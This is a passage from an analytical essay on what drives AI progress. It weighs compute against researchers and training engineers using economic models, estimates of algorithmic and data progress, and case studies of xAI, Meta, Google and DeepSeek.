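| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77 to 90 percent went to experiments, broadly defined to include synthetic data and models the companies never released. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on running models in 2024, according to reports collected by Epoch AI, so experiments took about two-thirds of its total compute bill. These are rough estimates. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, which could double the cost of that stage. The OpenAI figure is also getting old. Cunningham and colleagues still relied on it in September 2026, although OpenAI had said in July that the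 share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose a lab puts 10 percent of its research chips into final runs at 40 percent utilization and the rest into experiments at 20 percent. Raising utilization to 50 percent in the final runs would increase the lab's useful computation by about 5 percent, compared with 41 percent for raising it to 30 percent in the experiments. The engineers who help research most may therefore be those who make ordinary jobs start quickly and fail less often, and few of them need experience with tens of thousands of chips.

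An idea can speed up experiments too, if it works on small models. With either kind of improvement, a lab that keeps its next model the same size can run more tests. If it trains a bigger model instead, tests close to that model's size also need more compute, and the lab may not be able to run more of them than before.

### Can people replace chips?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. Researchers can substitute for compute by designing experiments more carefully or learning what they need from smaller ones. But researchers and compute are complements if every idea eventually needs a large test.

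A standard formula covers both cases. If K is research compute and L is the number of people, then

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and at 0 only the scarcer input matters. With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, extra staff would multiply research effort as follows:

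| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the staff | Unlimited staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity matters little to a lab that hires a few more people, but a great deal to one that could add thousands of AI researchers. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* says that with an elasticity of 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only by a factor of about 30.

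Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from labs' past behavior. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the periods they list add up to only 25. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages goes with 2 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

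They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes people and compute strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model that a lab could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without more large experiments.

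The two versions give different answers because one uses the price of a chip-hour and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Suppose a chip-hour falls to a tenth of its price while frontier models grow a hundredfold. A frontier-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the raw-compute version, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace other inputs. In the frontier-experiment version, they spent more on it even though it had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't manage without it.

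The comparison therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough to test an idea. Josephson also identifies this as a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* The answer probably varies by idea. A bug fix or a faster kernel hardly needs a frontier-sized test, but a new form of attention may well need one because of the crossing scaling laws described earlier.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, which then tests only whether labs with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative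 to compute prices. They employed hardly any fewer. This might be because people and experiments are complements, but the headcounts also include product and operations staff, whom a growing company hires for other reasons. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

The raw-compute result is also shaky, because the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when the researchers calculated compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

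There is no good later estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and list nothing newer. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited the 2025 findings for the possibility that compute for experiments is a bottleneck, but left that bottleneck out of its model.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use an elasticity of 1 as a middle case. They guess that labs spend 59 to 75 percent of their research money on compute and the rest on people. In a competitive market, those shares show how much each input contributes, so they set γ, the weight on compute, at about 0.67. Doubling the staff would then multiply research effort by 1.26, and doubling the compute would multiply it by 1.59. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers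 and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

None of this compares researchers with training engineers, because L combines the two. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish separate figures so that economists could treat the two groups as different inputs. Until labs do, the estimates can at most show how far researchers and engineers together can make up for a shortage of chips.

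### Does compute matter more than either skill?

Some people conclude that compute limits labs more than either kind of talent does, and demand for chips supports this view. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing 3 to 4 times a year while demand is growing about 10 times, so researchers increasingly have to compete with paying customers for chips.

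Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could reach the frontier through innovation. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. An innovation narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than the lab with more, and the essay examines three ways this could happen.

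A poorer lab could try to compete by having better ideas. It has a stronger incentive to save compute, and it can risk an unusual training recipe because a failed run costs it less. But a richer lab can test more ideas, gains more from those that work best at large scale, and can outbid the poorer lab for talent. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The essay also points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google.

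Labs can also copy, as several did with reasoning models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A lab that copies still has to work out which details matter and then complete its own training run, which might take another three months. Rich labs also copy, and open models make that easy.

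The most promising route is to train on the output of a rival's model, a loose form of distillation. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while models distilled from it with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks the gap severalfold but doesn't close a tenfold gap, and that the poorer labs probably can't fully make up the difference.

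Suppose a poor lab has to close a tenfold gap with its rival, and distillation gives it a factor of 4 and a better-run cluster another 1.5. It still needs ideas worth a factor of about 1.7 that its rival doesn't have. On Amodei's scale, that is three small discoveries or one medium-sized one. That is conceivable, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out success after a breakthrough as large as reasoning. It becomes much harder without distillation, or if the rival's cluster runs equally well. With neither advantage, the lab would need about thirteen discoveries worth a factor of 1.2 each, and it would have to keep all of them secret.

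The historical part of the argument is weaker. Labs with a lot of compute produced many of the important ideas, but good ideas also attract the money that buys compute. OpenAI's record fits both explanations.

Ranking compute above talent also overlooks that the terms in the formula multiply. A multiplier of 1.5 is worth as much as 50% more chips. At 2024–25 spending levels, that was about $2.5 billion a year for OpenAI's research and development and about $70 million for MiniMax's. So even if compute remains the largest single input, the same researcher or engineer is worth far more to a lab with a large cluster, which helps explain why rich labs can pay so much.

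Having the chips is clearly not enough. xAI has one of the largest collections of GPUs in the industry and is now part of SpaceX. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two companies. Anthropic and Google evidently expect to earn more from the chips than they pay in rent. Some of that comes from their customers and products, so the rent doesn't measure the value of their researchers and engineers. It does show that a lab short of chips can rent them from a competitor, whereas a team that knows how to use them is much harder to rent.

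## How much of past progress came from new ideas?

Compute multipliers accumulate, so we should be able to estimate how much of AI's past progress came from better methods and how much from bigger clusters. The cleanest way to separate the two is to run the methods of one period on the hardware of another. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. Researchers ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better chips.

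Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, did something similar in 2022 with a neural network that LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept the network at its original size but gave it a modern loss function, optimizer and regularization (ways of stopping a network from memorising its examples). Ho and colleagues report that it made 60 percent fewer errors. Because he changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed to any single idea.

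Frontier language models cost too much to rerun like this, so Ho and colleagues worked backwards from published results. They collected more than 400 models and could use about 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. For each they had its size, the amount of training data, its date, and how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They then took the scaling law L(N, D) and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

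N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

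Progress in methods is therefore whatever growth in size and data doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left over after economists have counted workers and machines.

Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the residual is a saving of about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute contributed slightly under two-thirds of the total.

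Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory for contributions that interact. Suppose a new idea alone improves a model as much as 10 times more compute would, a bigger cluster alone as much as 1,000 times more, and both together as much as 100,000 times more. The idea adds a factor of 10 if it is counted first and 100 if it is counted second. Averaging these factors on a logarithmic scale gives the idea a factor of 32 and, by the same calculation, the cluster 3,200. By this method, better algorithms explain 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in language models and scale explains the rest. The share from algorithms fell over time. It was 41 percent between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7 percent between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

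### What the residual hides

Better methods and bigger clusters arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Anson Ho, the lead author, later wrote for Epoch AI that his formula had assumed equally good methods at every lab at any given moment, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress might therefore be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

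Simpler approaches have worse problems. One such approach is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho found published estimates ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess in 2026, including post-training, was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, but Ho doesn't think the two designs differ nearly enough to explain this.

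These figures hardly reflect the quality of training engineering. They count the operations a training run needed, so a lab that ran at 20 percent utilization looks the same as one that ran at 50 percent. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that engineers have to keep inventing things just to hold utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. To outsiders, a lab that does this seems to have bought more compute without improving its methods. The million-fold growth in compute therefore reflects years of engineering as well as spending, and the large share of progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to compute is not evidence that engineers mattered little.

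The same work can also end up on the other side of the ledger. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods were saving about a factor of 4 a year, up from 1.68 in an estimate his team published in 2020. Byrnes suspects some double counting. If a lab's utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent when it adds chips, and engineers bring it back to 60, the lab might record a multiplier of 1.5. An outsider who then multiplies this by the growth in chips has counted one gain twice. (Byrnes says he has never trained a language model himself and feels odd correcting Amodei, but the arithmetic holds whoever does it.)

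These estimates also mostly leave out post-training. Ho and colleagues excluded it deliberately, and nobody outside the labs has enough data on post-training compute to fit a trend. According to one estimate in Epoch AI's collection, the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks, though they also cost more to run.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the ideas behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They trained small Transformers, replaced modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the optimizer, the method for representing word order, and the normalization that keeps the model's internal numbers in a sensible range. Most replacements raised the compute needed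 by less than a factor of 2, and the common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read. All the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. The gains measured in separate experiments multiply to 21.7, so combining figures this way can badly overstate what a lab gets by adopting every improvement. Even with generous allowances for things the team didn't test (factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens), the total was only about 76, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

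The experiments had used tiny models, so the team checked whether the gains depended on size. For each design, they fitted a curve in which the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to 1/C^α, where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute cuts the Transformer's avoidable loss by 19 percent. An LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute for the same cut. The Transformer's lead in compute efficiency therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute, even without new ideas. The exponent was already 0.089 for a Transformer with parts from around 2017, so later improvements hardly changed it.

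The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised labs with more compute to spend most of it on a larger model and comparatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model and data should grow about equally. A typical notable model in 2023 used about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. For that much compute, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use for the old rule give a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while their formulas for the new rule give 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The model trained under the new rule reaches the old one's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

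At that scale, the gains since the LSTM look like this:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the old balance of size and data | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller improvements together | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The 352 is an extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the final runs took three days on eight GPUs, and 2023 compute was roughly 100,000 times that of the largest LSTM. If the gap between the two exponents changes by 25 percent in either direction, with the curve still passing through the loss measured at 10^16 operations, the total of 3,360 could fall to 485 or rise to 35,860. Epoch AI, quoting an earlier version of the paper, gave more than 20,000, though for about eight times as much compute.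 The LSTM might also have performed better with better settings, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

The total also falls further short of Ho's estimate than Gundlach and colleagues report. They put the gap between their 3,360 and Ho's 22,000 at 6.5 times, but their figure covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho's covers 2014 to 2023. At Ho's rate, the longer period would give about 93,000, and the gap would be 28 times. Ideas nobody tested and better data could account for much of that gap.

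Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider it conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress brought larger gains at larger scales. That conclusion seems too strong given experiments on such small models, but the direction of the result is believable. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved more steeply with scale than LSTMs did.

If this is right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. Both figures are correct, but the lab can use only the second to judge whether its researchers have found anything new recently.

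### Is it mostly the data?

None of this work can separate improvements in models from improvements in training data. A model may reach the same loss with fewer tokens because it learns more from each token or because the tokens are better. In Ho and colleagues' breakdown, most of the algorithmic gain appears as more efficient use of data. Ho later noted that this is consistent with better data being the cause, but called it weak evidence because small changes to the fit could reverse the result.

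Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which is about two years older. The two have practically identical architectures and training setups, he says, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 saw mostly random web pages. Qwen3 saw huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, designed to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to setting an exam for a child from the jungle and for one whose parents have drilled it since birth. (The jungle child would presumably win at jungle skills, and he suspects that Llama 2 knows more about obscure internet forums from 2008.)

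He admits that the essay relies on his experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. As an experiment, he suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data, all with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He strongly expected them to come from the data.

A year later, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran roughly this experiment. They chose a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Loss on different texts isn't comparable,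 so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

With 10^19 training operations, the new data contributed a factor of 12, or about 51 percent a year, and the new recipe a factor of 3.7, or about 24 percent a year. The recipe figure is close to the estimate by Byrnes, who read the literature and guessed that improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer had added less than a factor of 10 from 2018 to 2026, or roughly 30 percent a year.

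Patel and Han say that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their effects accounts for 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Yet a model with both the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as one with both from 2019, judging by their combined rate of 57 percent a year. Independent improvements should have multiplied to a 44-fold gain. Some of the shortfall may be noise, but it looks like the same overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found.

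The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a mixture of scientific papers, code, legal opinions and other sources, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because legal opinions don't help much with general-knowledge questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a programming benchmark.

A more serious problem is that 10^19 operations is almost 4 million times less than Meta used for Llama 3. Small models have little capacity, so junk text harms them more. Patel and Han suspect that a frontier model does better with an enormous, less filtered dataset, since strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to be trained on it dozens of times. They also argue that model research has mainly made large-scale training possible, by keeping gradients from exploding and memory from running out. None of that helps a model small enough to train without trouble,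 so the factor of 3.7 probably understates what recipes contribute at a frontier lab.

Their experiment also leaves out much of the data work that Millidge has in mind. Most of the collections are different selections from the same web crawl. Frontier labs now pay doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites for models to practise on. Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, and as far as he could tell most of it came from the big labs.

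Data work doesn't fit neatly under either idea generation or training engineering. Processing a crawl of the whole web is a large computing job. Choosing a filter is experimental research, since testing one usually means training a model on the filtered data. Writing medical questions requires a doctor. Labs can buy much of this work, so it is less scarce than the ability to recognise the next Transformer, but knowing what to buy is harder and is a form of research taste.

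Data and algorithms are also hard to separate when a model produces its own training material. A collection of automatically marked mathematics problems was much less useful before researchers worked out how to do reinforcement learning on it. Millidge counts that work among the few truly algorithmic improvements with a massive effect, though he adds that it also depended heavily on data. He also saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more again, as labs adopted larger changes to attention and began to replace the Adam family of optimizers.

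### What is an idea worth?

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gained in pretraining between 2012 and 2023. That supports Sutskever's view that people who originate ideas matter enormously, but it also means they seldom make such a large difference. Because Google had published the Transformer, a lab could have gone from 2018 to 2023 without designing an original architecture and missed little of the gain.

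The second-largest gain, from rebalancing size and data, fits Joseph's "careful science of the basics" much better. Later researchers traced the 2020 error to experiments on models that were too small, parameters the team hadn't counted, and a badly chosen warm-up period at the start of training. Fixing it took expensive runs at many sizes and enough care to notice that the accepted rule was wrong, but no new concept. Byrnes adds that the mistake did little harm until models became very large, so hardly anyone had a reason to look for it earlier.

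When an idea's benefit grows with scale, the labs with the most compute gain the most from it. With the exponents above, a lab with 100 times the compute of another would have gained about six times as much efficiency from adopting the Transformer. The inventors needed only one machine with eight GPUs to show that the design worked, but most of its eventual advantage over the LSTM appeared on clusters that other people built and kept running. In the Shapley example, the extra factor of 10 requires both the idea and the cluster, and splitting it equally between them is just a convention.

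Small tests can also miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A lab that screens proposals on small models would reject these methods, and nothing in its records would show the mistake. If it instead adopted a method that helps only at small scale, it could see the mistake in the results of the large run.

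The many small improvements look unimpressive in these studies, but the studies tested published methods outside the frontier labs, which keep most of their own methods secret. The studies also measure only efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues note that a newer kind of normalization and better learning-rate schedules saved little compute but made training more stable, which matters a great deal to a lab whose run occupies a data center for months. Small gains still compound if a lab has people who can run hundreds of well-controlled ablations and work out which gains remain when the changes are combined.

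The share of past progress that came from new ideas is a poor guide to how many large ideas remain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the influence of such algorithms as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said that much depends, for him, on how far the Transformer with reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, another idea as big as the Transformer may remain to be found, but if it is small, the remaining gains will have to come from data, chips and the people who run them.

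## What do the records of particular labs show?

Labs have had very different supplies of chips, engineers and researchers, so their histories are a rough test of what matters most. But several things changed at once in every company, and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed employees or from analysts who sell research to investors.

### xAI and its half a million chips

xAI had built one of the world's largest collections of GPUs very quickly, and its owner had declared everyone there an engineer. In March 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the company was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that nine of his 11 co-founders had left since 2024, along with about a dozen senior engineers. xAI had also reportedly paused its biggest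 project, an agent meant to do any office job, after the man in charge quit within weeks of his appointment.

Musk hired two people from the coding-tool company Cursor and went back through old applications, apologising to the "many talented people" xAI had turned down. If those applicants were as talented as he said, xAI caused part of its shortage by rejecting them, and that part is weak evidence of how many good engineers there are.

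The rebuilt company's models are good but slightly behind the best. Grok 4.7 scored 1638 on a test of knowledge work by AI agents, ahead of Google's newest model at 1609, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), a report by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. But on 10 November, Musk said that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK.

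So a huge cluster doesn't guarantee the best model, even at a company that puts engineering first. What xAI lacked is less clear. Its reported utilization of 11 percent suggests a shortage of training engineering, or at least of good scheduling, and nothing in the record shows a shortage of ideas. The departures could also explain the low utilization. If 40 percent of a team leaves each year, only 36 percent of a system's builders remain after two years, and the newcomers have to work out why it behaves as it does. The Grok team also can't use all of the company's chips, since SpaceX rents some out to rivals.

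### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's record suggests that skill in training engineering is not enough. Its engineers kept Llama 3's training running with very little manual intervention, and later ran jobs on far larger clusters. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many users, and Meta delayed the release of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave several technical reasons that July. One was chunked attention, which compares each token only with earlier tokens in its own chunk of the text. In a text of 64,000 tokens, ordinary attention compares each token with 32,000 earlier ones on average, while chunks of 8,000 tokens cut that to 4,000. But in a layer that uses chunked attention, the first token of a new chunk gets no information from earlier tokens, which is a problem for a model whose reasoning runs across many chunks. An ablation on short texts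 wouldn't show any harm, because each text would fit into one chunk.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Meta had put some architectural choices into the model without proper ablations, and that nobody had decided which of several competing research directions to follow. If that is accurate, Meta was short of research taste and careful experiments rather than people who could keep a cluster running. Llama 4 was the first Llama to use a mixture-of-experts design, so some experience from Llama 3 didn't carry over.

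Meta responded in mid-2025 by buying 49 percent of the data supplier Scale AI for about $14 billion, putting Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offering rivals' researchers enormous pay. In *RSI's human factors* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has written a book on post-training, says that the old Llama organization was known for political infighting and that Meta was right to "torch" it.

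The new unit's Muse models have done much better. In August 2026, Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis said that Meta's model ranked above Google's strongest released model. On the knowledge-work test in October, Muse Wonder scored 1659, between Grok 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 1678. These are Elo scores. On the usual Elo scale, Muse's 50-point lead over Google's model means it would win about 57 percent of direct comparisons, so the four companies were close.

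Meta changed its leaders, researchers and structure at about the same time and kept buying computing power, so its recovery doesn't show which change mattered. The recovery does suggest that a very rich company can replace much of a failing team in about a year if it already has the chips and is willing to pay almost anything.

### Google without Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer

Google's case comes closest to a test of how much individuals matter, because it lost several of its best-known people in seven weeks. Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, was one of the leaders of Gemini. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back, along with key colleagues and technology from his start-up Character.AI (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). Dean co-founded Google Brain and started the programme that makes TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Sanjay Ghemawat, who left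 with him, was one of Google's most senior engineers. Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals are known mainly for research.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | Shazeer announces his move to OpenAI; John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, leaves for Anthropic the same week |
| By 21 July | Google has started pretraining Gemini 4 |
| 5 August | Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals leave to found Discovery Loop; Demis Hassabis gives up running Google DeepMind |
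| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon ties with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon is third, behind the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models |

Two days after Dean's departure, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026) that Google would keep releasing models but that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Google had the top-ranked model 82 days later.

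Google released Argon and Carbon only to selected users at first. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) describes Argon's first users as a small group of cybersecurity partners. But *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, as available to the public. The models' ranks are easier to compare than their scores because Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October. Still, the first jump was large. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Argon 53 points, compared with 30 for the last Gemini model above the small Flash class, released more than seven months earlier.

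The slump came before the departures, so they didn't cause it. Shazeer and Dean were both still at the company when Google promised at its May conference to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three DeepMind engineers who blamed the delays on a failure to make coding a priority. One said Google had been preoccupied in 2025 with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. He said that by the time a lab notices such a mistake, months have passed, and "then it also becomes political". Google told Nolan that the model was still in testing, but Kan and colleagues believed the company had quietly cancelled it. They were probably right, since the next large Gemini that Google released was Argon.

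Google then fixed the weakness quickly. In July, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named coding as something to improve and said Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*). By November, Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, compared with 58 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, at a little over half of Opus's cost per task. This speed fits the engineers' account better than the idea that Google had no one who could do the work.

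It is too early to conclude that Dean and Shazeer were replaceable. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* announced in July that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Dean and the others who left in August were still there. Shazeer had been gone for at most five weeks, and settling a training recipe takes months of experiments, so he probably influenced the recipe too. Google has shown that it could finish and improve a model without these people. It should become clearer whether Google can also conceive the next one without them when it releases a model whose design began after August.

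The effects of people and money also can't be separated in this case. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google is investing in the company that Dean and his colleagues left to start. Few labs could lose so many senior people and still have their own chips, a large research staff and the revenue to keep going.

### DeepSeek's rule for busy cables

The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot had far fewer chips than any of these companies. They have a reputation for letting the same people work on algorithms, data and infrastructure. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, contains a good example of what that makes possible.

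Each mixture-of-experts layer in the model has 256 experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert handles every token. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China with slower links to comply with US export rules. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the links within a server carried about 160 gigabytes a second and the network between servers about 50. The 256 experts were spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so each server held 32 experts. If the router picked a token's eight experts at random, they would be on 5.3 servers on average, and sometimes on all eight.

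DeepSeek dealt with this partly by changing how data moved. The system sends one copy of the token over the slow network to each server that needs it, and the fast links inside that server pass it to the right chips. DeepSeek also changed the model. For each server, the router adds up the token's two highest scores among the experts there. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals, then picks the best eight experts from the 128 on those servers.

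The numbers fit together neatly. While the network delivers four copies of a token, the fast links can deliver

4 × 160/50 = 12.8

copies. A token could therefore use about 13 experts without waiting longer for the network than it does with eight.

The rule does restrict the model, because a token's fourth-best expert might be on a fifth server and be replaced by a worse expert. A network engineer couldn't say how much that matters, since it depends on what the experts learn when the rule applies throughout training. A researcher who looked only at the loss would have had no reason to restrict the router. The two kinds of knowledge may have come from different people, but whoever proposed the rule had to know both that routers can tolerate such limits and how fast the cables were.

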